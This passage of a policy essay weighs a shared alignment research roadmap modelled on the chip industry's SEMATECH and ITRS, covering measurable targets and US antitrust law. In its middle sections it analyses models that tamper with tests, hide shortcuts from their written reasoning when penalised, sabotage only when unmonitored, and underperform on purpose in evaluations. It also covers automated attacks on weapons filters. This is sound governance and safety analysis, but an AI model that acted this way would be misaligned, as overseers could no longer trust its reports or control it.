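The researchers give a different account of the firings. Korbak was told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.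 It also says that the three had followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. It may have had good grounds, since a company that works with an outside evaluator still has secrets and can reasonably insist on rules about them. But the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. That is a problem for any joint research, because an engineer who goes to a roadmap meeting has to know beforehand what it is safe to say.

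SEMATECH had dealt with this by making the exchange of information part of the job. Engineers on loan from member companies filled about 90 percent of the technical posts in its programme for larger wafers, so that they could take what they learned back to their employers. Spencer thought that companies also had to promote or otherwise reward the people they sent, or the best ones would leave for a competitor. AI developers would similarly need to write rules on what staff may disclose and ensure that disclosing it does not harm their careers. After the dismissals, some of the people best suited to this work may prefer to avoid it.

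### Who would play the part of the equipment suppliers

The chipmakers could keep their recipes out of the consortium because much of what they needed was in machines they bought from suppliers. A supplier gained from knowing every customer's needs, since it could then build one machine and sell it to all of them. Moore recalled that many suppliers were small companies whose fortunes depended on a single product. The suppliers formed their own organisation to work with SEMATECH, and it had a seat on the consortium's board, according to Flamm and Wang.

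Frontier developers have no such industry for safety. They build many of their safety tools themselves, on top of models that only they can fully inspect. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, come closest to being suppliers, because an evaluator that works with several developers can learn what all of them find difficult. But a developer can usually release a model without an outside evaluation, and the evaluator depends on the developer for access, so it can't easily object if the developer ignores it.

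Nvidia already sells to most of the developers and gains from knowing what they all want, which so far has mainly been computing power. It would be an obvious company to build hardware that could help verify what a model is doing, if developers wanted it enough to pay for it. Universities could do some of the suppliers' research, especially on interpretability, but they are not set up to maintain a tool for years and help users when it breaks.

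More suppliers might appear if selling safety tools were profitable. Delaney and colleagues name three reasons for a developer to invest in safety research: its reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Each could also be a reason to buy safety tools from a supplier. For example, a rule that companies must be able to explain an AI system's decisions would create a market for interpretability tools, and one supplier could serve all the developers.

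Even with a market, suppliers would take a risk by following the developers' plan. Some equipment makers spent $25 million or more on each machine to meet the chipmakers' timetable for larger wafers. Then demand fell, the chipmakers postponed the change, and the suppliers who had kept to the schedule were worse off than those who had ignored it. Ham and colleagues conclude that a shared roadmap can increase the risk from unexpected events, because so many companies bet on the same plan.

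A small company that builds a tool for reading models' reasoning would run the same risk if developers switched to models that reason without writing anything down. The Japanese chipmakers in Selete took on more of this risk by paying for the expensive test wafers and a larger share of development costs. AI developers could do the same by paying for safety tools in advance or promising to buy those that work.

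## What targets an alignment roadmap could set

An AI developer that promises to buy a safety tool before it exists has to specify what the tool must do. A chipmaker could do this with a number, such as a maximum variation of 1.8 nanometres in the printed length of gates. A request for a tool that "makes the model honest" is much less specific, so the developer and the tool's builder could later disagree about whether it works.

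### What made a chip target usable

Gate length is a physical quantity that is the same whoever measures it and does not change when measured. Engineers at different companies used comparable instruments. The industry also knew how gate length affected a processor's speed, so planners could start from the performance they wanted and work back to a value for each supplier.

Nobody can measure a model's alignment in this way. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any, so most alignment research deals only with behaviour. Honesty, for example, is hard to measure. Researchers can define a lie as a statement that the model assesses as false, and interpretability tools can sometimes find that assessment inside the model, but when they can't, researchers have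 no working definition of a lie.

Testers can at least count behaviour, for example by giving a programming assistant 1,000 tasks and recording how often it tampers with the software tests. But the count depends on which tasks they choose, unlike a transistor's gate length, which doesn't depend on the microscope used to measure it.

Common measurement looks like the easiest of the chipmakers' advantages to copy. Tests of a model's values can give very different results when simple details of the experiment change, and methods for assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Developers could fix part of this by agreeing on the tasks, the tools and time a model is allowed, and the scoring.

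It is harder to show that better test results bring the final goal closer. A test may measure skill at taking tests, or its results may not carry over to real use. One model reliably gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. The model could still have scored very well on a safety test made up of ordinary requests.

Chipmakers could also divide a target among their suppliers. The nearest equivalent in AI is a series of safeguards. Suppose a model might try to sabotage its developer's work, a monitor watches for this, and the computer system limits the damage if the monitor fails. Then:

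chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the monitor misses it × chance that containment then fails

If a model attempts sabotage on 1 in 1,000 tasks, a monitor misses 1 in 100 attempts, and 1 in 10 missed attempts causes harm, then one task in a million would lead to harm. A different group could work on reducing each of these rates. But if the model attempts sabotage only when the monitor cannot see it, the monitor misses nearly every attempt, and the chance of harm rises to about 1 in 10,000 tasks. The monitor's average score on other tests would not reveal this. Developers could therefore split an alignment target into parts, but they would have to measure the safeguards together, against a model that is trying to get past them.

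### The Singapore Consensus as a candidate roadmap

The Singapore Consensus is the obvious starting point for a shared plan. It has three parts, on assessment, development and control, and each is divided into narrower subjects. Risk assessment, for example, includes audits and benchmarks, forecasting, secure facilities for outside evaluators, metrology, tests for dangerous abilities, and the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

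The process was also somewhat like the chipmakers'. A planning committee of eight academics wrote a draft that drew on lists of research priorities, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore in April 2025, and the committee revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors included staff from all three companies and from Meta and xAI.

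But they contributed as individuals, and no company signed. The ITRS was not binding either, but the chipmakers' trade associations backed it. OpenAI does not have to explain why it is not working on a subject that two of its employees helped put on a list.

The chapter on risk assessment is the most natural place for numbers, but it has no dates, required values or owners. It describes "frontiers for future work", such as better ways to bring out harmful abilities during a test. A laboratory can choose a research topic from these, but cannot tell how good the method has to be, when anyone will need it, or whether another laboratory is already working on it.

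Risk thresholds are the most promising item for a requirements table. A threshold is a level of risk, often defined by a model's score on a test, at which the developer has to act. The Singapore Consensus lists carefully defined thresholds among what rivals may want to share for their own benefit. Agreed thresholds would provide the table's column headings, but researchers would still have to work out what a safeguard must achieve at each level.

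### What the developers publish

Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety work listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda in 2025 as "None", apart from the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. This does not mean that OpenAI did no alignment research, since the same review lists several teams there. The Singapore Consensus also cites an OpenAI page on the company's general approach to safety, but an outside researcher could not find out from OpenAI which alignment problems it planned to solve, or in what order.

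OpenAI publishes dated goals for what its models should be able to do. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal on time. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the researcher could set its own questions. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it could not assume alignment and safety would keep pace, and it gave no date for any alignment result.

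Google has published a much fuller plan. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a largely admiring commentary, describes it as a 145-page document that explains its choices and answers objections. That makes the plan useful for comparing approaches, which is roughly what the AI Roadmap Institute once hoped to do.

Anthropic comes closest to having a roadmap like the chipmakers'. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing severe risks, now requires the company to publish plans for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives each current goal a target date and records whether the company met, moved or dropped the goal. Anthropic hopes the published goals will push its departments to work together and that other developers will publish their own. The public version leaves out some details to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers.

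On October 19, 2026, Anthropic retired the alignment goal in its roadmap, saying it wanted to spend more time reflecting on which goals work best in this area. That left five dated goals and none for alignment, a gap that Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Anthropic completed a goal on testing its safeguards the same month, and comparing the two goals helps show what makes a target workable.

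The safeguards goal concerned the filters that stop people from using Anthropic's models to make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find ways past these filters. It committed to building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that would do at least as well as all of them combined. The resulting automated attacker worked on the same eight questions as the outsiders, against three generations of filters. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and tied it in the other, taking one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early.

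Anthropic's alignment goal, preserved in its *Previous goals*, concerned Claude's Constitution, a document that describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic was to keep the document up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess each new model's behaviour, partly with interpretability tools. These are mostly activities, so Anthropic could complete them without knowing whether Claude had become better aligned. The goal also included a longer-term aim that serious violations "in ways that Claude itself could detect" should be rare. It did not define "rare", and Claude would be assessing its own behaviour.

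The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. There may have been nothing to find, or the checker may have missed the same things as the earlier reviews. The result would be zero either way. The safeguards goal avoided this ambiguity because Anthropic could compare its own method with an outside standard, the human attackers.

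### An illustrative requirements table

The rows below show what an alignment requirements table might look like. No developer has adopted them, and the values are only examples. The status labels follow the ITRS. White means the problem is solved, interim means there is a work-around, and red means nobody knows a solution. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with a test.

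| Measure | Required value | Capability level | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning | Down by half during training | Completes two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | White |
| Share of shortcuts that the model takes without mentioning them | At most 5 percent | Completes two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Red |
| Questions on which an automated attacker gets past the weapons filter in 48 hours | 0 of 8 | Could help expert teams make biological weapons | Interim |
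| Sabotage attempts in staged tests | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | Runs research projects without direction | Red |

### Less talk of shortcuts

Reducing mentions of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning might seem a reasonable target. Testers can count them easily, and two laboratories that use the same list of words will get the same count.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which this number improved. In a small training run, separate from any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. As Cheng quotes the results, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent during training, which would comfortably meet the requirement in the table. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from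 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, and the model took 1,000 of them in some period at the start. It would have mentioned 888 and not mentioned 112. By the end, it would have taken 1,260 over the same amount of work, with 801 mentioned and 459 not. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only about 10 percent. The count of words fell much further, perhaps because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

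The incentives explain how this can happen. Let R be the extra reward from a successful shortcut and P the penalty for writing about it. Compared with honest work, the model's gain is:

- R − P from a shortcut that it mentions
- R from a shortcut that it does not mention

Staying silent about a shortcut earns more reward than admitting it whenever the penalty P is greater than zero. A larger penalty only widens the difference, because honest work still earns no extra reward. To make honest work the better choice, the developer has to detect the shortcut from the model's actions.

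Google also looked at a comparable run in which it calculated the penalty without using the reasoning. Talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. It was still one small run, and the measures of cheating were indirect, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models, but the direction of the effect is less doubtful. The Singapore Consensus describes an earlier model that wrote "let's hack" before exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

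Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models.

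Chipmakers also found ways to look good on paper, such as letting node names drift away from any real dimension. But renaming a node didn't change the length of its gates, which a customer could still check under a microscope. By contrast, training a model on a measure changes the model, and can make the measure wrong. This can happen even if a roadmap's targets are never used in training, because researchers who try 20 training methods and keep the one with the best score may pick the one that hides shortcuts best.

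### Silent shortcuts, filters and sabotage

Measuring the share of silent shortcuts would have exposed the problem in Google's run, since 36.4 percent is far above the 5 percent limit. This measure is better because it compares what the model wrote with what it did. Testers could plant known shortcuts in their tasks and record which ones the model takes.

The measure has two weaknesses. Testers will miss some silent shortcuts, so the reported share will be too low. If a model takes 64 shortcuts openly and 36 silently, and the testers find only half of the silent ones, they will report a silent share of 22 percent instead of 36 percent. A model could also pass by taking more shortcuts openly, since 5 silent shortcuts are 5 percent of 100 but only 0.5 percent of 1,000. The table would need another row for the total number of shortcuts.

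Under the ITRS's one-fifth rule for measuring instruments, testers would have to measure a share of 5 percent to within 1 percentage point. For 95 percent confidence, they would need about 1,800 shortcuts, which would take about 90,000 tasks if the model takes a shortcut in one task out of 50. Running that many tasks would be expensive but possible, and easier for a frontier developer than for a university.

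The weapons filter requirement is the closest of the four to a chip target. An automated attacker can apply the same effort to every company's filter, and getting past the filter is very close to the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic has also shown that such an attacker can compete with skilled people.

But the attacker used to test filters keeps changing. A filter that holds against the 2026 version may fail against the 2027 one, so the table would have to name a version. Developers would then learn to beat that version, which real criminals would not be using. Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers because they keep adapting. Eight questions are also very few. A company that shared its attacker with rivals would be giving them a tool for defeating filters. The filter requirement also measures protection against misuse rather than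 alignment, so a badly misaligned model could meet it.

The limit on sabotage attempts is closest to what people fear most from misaligned AI, and it is the hardest to check. If a tester runs n independent tasks and sees no sabotage, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without sabotage. A model that met this limit could still attempt sabotage up to 100 times a day if it did a million tasks a day, so the right limit depends on how well the other safeguards work.

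Many clean tests also prove little if the model can tell tests from real work and behaves better in tests. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so developers take the possibility seriously. Until they can rule it out, the entry should be red, however many more tests of the same kind the model passes.

Usable targets tend to be the ones less directly related to alignment. A roadmap could fairly soon set numerical targets for filters, agreement between testers and known kinds of cheating. For a model's underlying goals, it could state a need, as the ITRS did for its replacement transistor, but the field doesn't know enough to justify a number.

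### Fifteen years or fifteen months

An alignment roadmap published at the end of 2026 with the ITRS's 15-year horizon would run to 2041. OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is only 15 months after publication. If the roadmap also had a complete edition every two years, as the ITRS did, the second edition would come out after that date.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research show how quickly a plan could go out of date. In October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March, according to the company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August they were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

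These numbers don't show that research as a whole has sped up as much. OpenAI notes that measures such as the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since it is uncertain how they relate to progress. The tasks that agents cannot do will take up more of people's time and become the new bottleneck. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once.

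Faster research could also help with alignment. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety too. If so, a red entry might turn yellow within months, but progress that fast would make a long schedule even less reliable. Even the chipmakers' predicted date for their red brick wall moved from one edition of their roadmap to the next.

Anthropic's dates are much closer. In October 2026 all its goals were due within nine months, the nearest in two. Even so, it had already postponed one deadline from May to September to free staff for other work. A company can plan its own projects over nine months, but that is too short for a university to hire doctoral students, or for a small company to develop a new tool and find customers.

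### Capability levels instead of dates

A roadmap can tie each requirement to what the models can do, so that no one has to guess how fast AI will improve. Developers would then have to meet the limit on silent shortcuts before their agents reach a certain capability level, whether that happens in 2027 or 2032. The alignment roadmap in AI 2040 is a draft plan for one company, with phases set by capability level.

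Several developers already manage risk this way. Google told the OECD that its safety framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic will extend its strongest current protections to more uses if it determines that a model could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic also thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large teams of top researchers by early 2027, and it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then. That expectation still stands after the alignment goal was retired, but it has no test of its own.

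The main drawback of tying requirements to capability levels is that research takes time, and a requirement is not much use if work on it starts only when models reach the level. Suppose that a monitoring method takes 18 months to develop and has to be ready when agents can complete projects of 160 working hours. If the project length agents can handle doubles every six months, it will double three times during the work, so researchers have to start when agents can handle 20 hours. If it doubles every three months, they have to start at two and a half hours. Planners therefore still have to forecast the pace of progress to know at which level work should start.

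The roadmap's editors could head each column of the table with a capability level and put the current estimate of its date underneath. As in the ITRS, a change to one top-level date could shift all the dates that depended on it, and the editors could revise the dates every few months instead of every year. Outside researchers would get a date to plan around and a warning about how uncertain it is.

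Levels also need careful definitions, because AI abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of the tasks that involve writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. An agent could therefore pass the "two-to-four-hour" level for one kind of work and be far below it for another. A roadmap should tie each requirement to the ability that creates the danger. For sabotage, this might be skill at breaking into computer systems, which an average over all research tasks would measure poorly.

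OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 were tied to a capability level, so they began on a day that nobody would have scheduled in advance. On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks triggered extra restrictions, and researchers could run the model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

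A chip company that missed a requirement usually had a worse chip to sell, or none, but an AI developer can miss a safety requirement and still have a very capable model. The table would show that the safeguard is late, and the developer would have to decide for itself whether to wait.

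## Whether antitrust law allows rivals to plan safety research together

Developers that miss a safety requirement might prefer to wait together, so that none loses customers to a rival that carries on. American antitrust law treats an agreement to wait much more harshly than an agreement to do research. The legal risk of a shared roadmap therefore depends mainly on whether it only plans research or also limits what the companies may build and sell.

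### Two tests for agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not consider whether it had any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harm to it.

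If five AI developers agreed to charge at least $30 a month for their chatbots and spend the extra revenue on safety, they would be fixing prices, and spending the money well would be no defence. If the same five jointly wrote a test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask how the joint work affected competition.

Joint planning can be risky even when the plan is harmless, because rivals may learn other things at the meetings. A developer that learns a competitor will release nothing before autumn has less reason to hurry. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition even without a formal agreement.

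The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins can normally collect treble damages, or three times the harm, so even a remote chance of losing can outweigh the benefit of shared research. A developer that splits a $10 million project equally with four rivals saves $8 million. If losing a suit over $1 billion of harm would cost it $3 billion, that saving exceeds the expected damages only when the chance of losing is below about 1 in 375, before legal fees.

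### The research acts of 1984 and 1993

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, after its supporters argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act protects joint ventures that do a broad range of work, including running experiments, testing engineering techniques, producing experimental prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information.

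A court has to judge such a venture by the rule of reason. A venture that wins in court may also recover its legal fees. To get the third protection, the limit on damages, the venture has to notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, listing its members and its aims. The agencies publish a notice, but they don't have to approve the plan. A plaintiff who later wins a suit over conduct within the notified scope can collect only actual damages. In the example above, the developer would risk $1 billion instead of $3 billion, and could accept up to a 1 in 125 chance of losing.

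The act does not protect exchanges of information among members about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. It also does not protect agreements that divide markets or restrict what members sell.

SEMATECH was founded three years after the first act and closely fitted its terms. Its members had agreed to do joint research and test machines, and the ban on selling chips kept the consortium out of commercial production, which the act did not cover until 1993. The companies could therefore expect a court to weigh the consortium's benefits if anyone sued, and they could limit the damages by notifying the agencies.

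The roadmap's contents probably protected it more than the act did. The act's rule-of-reason clause covers people who make or perform a contract, and an engineer who helped fill in a requirements table had not promised anything. But a plaintiff would also have struggled to find a restraint of trade, because the ITRS disclaimed any commitment, avoided judgments about particular products, and left companies free to beat its dates. Its cost tables came closest to the subjects the act excludes, but they set targets for the industry as a whole.

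The chipmakers who wanted a slower cycle in the 2000s had no such protection. An agreement not to introduce a new node for three years would have limited output, so even companies that trusted each other to slow down would have had a legal reason not to make one.

### The withdrawn guidelines

From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines for judging collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful. A research collaboration qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

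The zones would have been of little use to a roadmap that all the leading developers joined. If two of the five American companies that train frontier models had worked together, the other three might have been enough for the collaboration to qualify. If all five had taken part, none of them would have been left as an independent effort.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, on the grounds that they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges Updating the Collaboration Guidelines* reports that the agencies advised businesses to review the statutes and case law for themselves when they announced the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into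 replacement guidance. Several organisations, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to address AI safety specifically. The agencies had issued nothing on AI safety by early August.

### Whether uncertainty deters cooperation

Felstead thinks that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation under the rule of reason, but that companies may avoid it anyway because they cannot be sure. Schnabel and Crane make the same argument in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026). They write that in-house lawyers cannot confidently let a researcher call a counterpart at another company, and that busy researchers may not bother to ask permission. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the main harm is the collaborations that never happen. That may well be right, but such harm is very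 hard to measure.

The most specific evidence comes from testimony by Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Schnabel and Crane quote him on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Meserole said that, because of antitrust concerns, the members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

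This is fairly good evidence because commercial secrecy explains it less well. All the members lose when someone copies their models, so they have a common interest in stopping it. The law could also plausibly explain why the two conversations differ. Identifying a suspicious account takes only information, while countering it might require several companies to refuse the same customer, which could look like a boycott. But Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from more legal protection, and the testimony concerns a threat to their business. Developers have less to gain from joint alignment research, so antitrust may not be the obstacle there. Schnabel and Crane themselves accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries play a part.

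Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement could not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. Schnabel and Crane think the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but that it made the law much clearer.

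### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI on July 23, 2026, with matching sponsors in the House. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies to the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- Fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, through theft, distillation or hidden development, in a way that threatens national security
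- Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- Disrupt critical infrastructure
- Reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system, including through deception by the system
- Improve AI autonomously in a way that creates one of these dangers
- Be open to unauthorised access that creates one of them or benefits one of the four countries

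Research on sabotage, monitoring or hidden reasoning would fit the fourth item well, but other alignment work, such as getting chatbots to flatter users less, probably would not.

**Information sharing.** Companies could exchange information about a covered risk and lend each other software, data or staff, but only in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under that standard, any other purpose could play only an insubstantial part, which could exclude training methods that make a model both safer and more useful. A company that receives information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The bill says that this clause does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or the exchange of price and cost information.

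**Coordinated delay.** Under the bill, companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce covered risks. For example, developers might want to give the government more than the 30 days of early access to new models that a recent executive order suggests, but only if their rivals did too. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval. The notice would be confidential, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn of the agreement. The bill's list of forbidden conduct, from price fixing to boycotts, does not apply to this clause, so the main limit on these agreements is the requirement that their only purpose be to reduce covered risks.

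**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued has to raise it. The company would then have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. Its records of what people said at each meeting would matter a great deal. Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

The Attorney General could seek an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies fail to prove their defence. Even if the conduct passes the purpose test, the Attorney General could stop it by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A joint delay might increase them if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

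Schnabel and Crane think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors, so a less involved reader might give more weight to the secrecy of the notices.

### The exemption and the defence bill

Reports disagree about whether the exemption became part of the annual defence bill. CU Times (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill in June by 18 votes to 9. The Congressional Record for July 13 shows that Schiff and Banks then filed their exemption as an amendment to the Senate bill. The amendment "was ordered to lie on the table", which means that the Senate did not adopt it that day but could take it up later.

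Two months later an unnamed person told Bloomberg that the defence bill now included the exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured it earlier in the year. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with one passed only by the Senate committee. Perhaps the bill's managers had agreed to include the exemption in a package of amendments that the full Senate had yet to vote on.

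In early December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still weighing chip export controls for the defence bill. The final text was therefore unsettled, and the exemption was not law, so developers planning a roadmap could not rely on it.

The July amendment protects companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the separate bill also protects the agreement to delay. If Congress enacted the amendment's wording, companies would therefore face less legal risk in discussing a delay than in agreeing to one.

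### The case against an exemption

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Lehane compared this to how airlines cooperate on safety. If OpenAI's lawyers agree, the law may deter developers less than its critics suggest. But Lehane did not describe the work in detail, and it may be the kind of cooperation that Felstead already expected to be lawful.

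Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that these established companies were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

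The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. An agreed slowdown could save each of them a lot of money on computing while their customers waited longer for better products. Leading companies could also choose safety standards that they already meet but a start-up cannot afford to meet.

Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too. One wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most would still welcome agency guidance, which is easier to correct than a statute. The Chamber published their answers without names or numbers, so the survey shows a range of informed opinion but gives little evidence of how common each view is.

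A private suit soon tested Lehane's confidence. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Nine days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for restraint, with support from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

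The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Courts have held that companies do not break Section 1 merely by following each other's lead, so a series of public statements in favour of slowing down is probably not enough. But the suit shows how quickly talk of a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit, whatever the agencies think of it. The Schiff-Banks bill might not have prevented the suit, since a company would still have to go to court to prove its defence.

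### A roadmap compared with a pause

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers a joint pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to break antitrust law. A developer may pause on its own, since that involves no agreement, or because a law requires it. A contract between developers to stop work when a model fails a safety test is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a limit on output. Developers might instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

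Safety is also a weak defence under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that this argument was contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers can hardly rely on that.

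Organisers of a research roadmap do not need that defence, because they can argue that the roadmap avoids duplicated work, lowers costs and produces better tools, all of which count as benefits under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that the economic case for joint research is strong before a product reaches the market, as long as the partners do not unnecessarily restrict later competition.

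A roadmap's legal position changes as it takes on more tasks. The table gives a rough reading of how current law and the Schiff-Banks bill would treat each task.

| What the developers do together | Likely test today | 1993 act | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| List unsolved safety problems | Rule of reason | Covers it within a contracted venture | Covers it for the listed risks |
| Build and try out common tests | Rule of reason | Covers it within a contracted venture | Covers it for the listed risks |
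| Exchange expected release dates | Rule of reason, with a higher risk | Covers it only if the research needs the dates | Covers it only if safety is the exclusive purpose |
| Promise to hold back models until a safeguard works | Possibly illegal in itself | Excludes it | Covers it after written notice |

Requirements tied to capability levels would need particular care because the editors would have to estimate when models will reach each level, and a developer's own forecast is close to a release plan. Publishing only an average would not hide much. If five developers submit forecasts and the average is 20 months, a developer that submitted 12 months can work out that the other four average 22. The editors could avoid the problem by using outside forecasts or publishing only a broad range.

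The wording of the requirements matters too. "Monitoring should catch 99 percent of sabotage attempts before agents can run research projects alone" states a research need, while "No member will release such agents until monitoring catches 99 percent" limits output. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A roadmap without them is legally safer but easier for developers to ignore.

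### Notification for a standing programme

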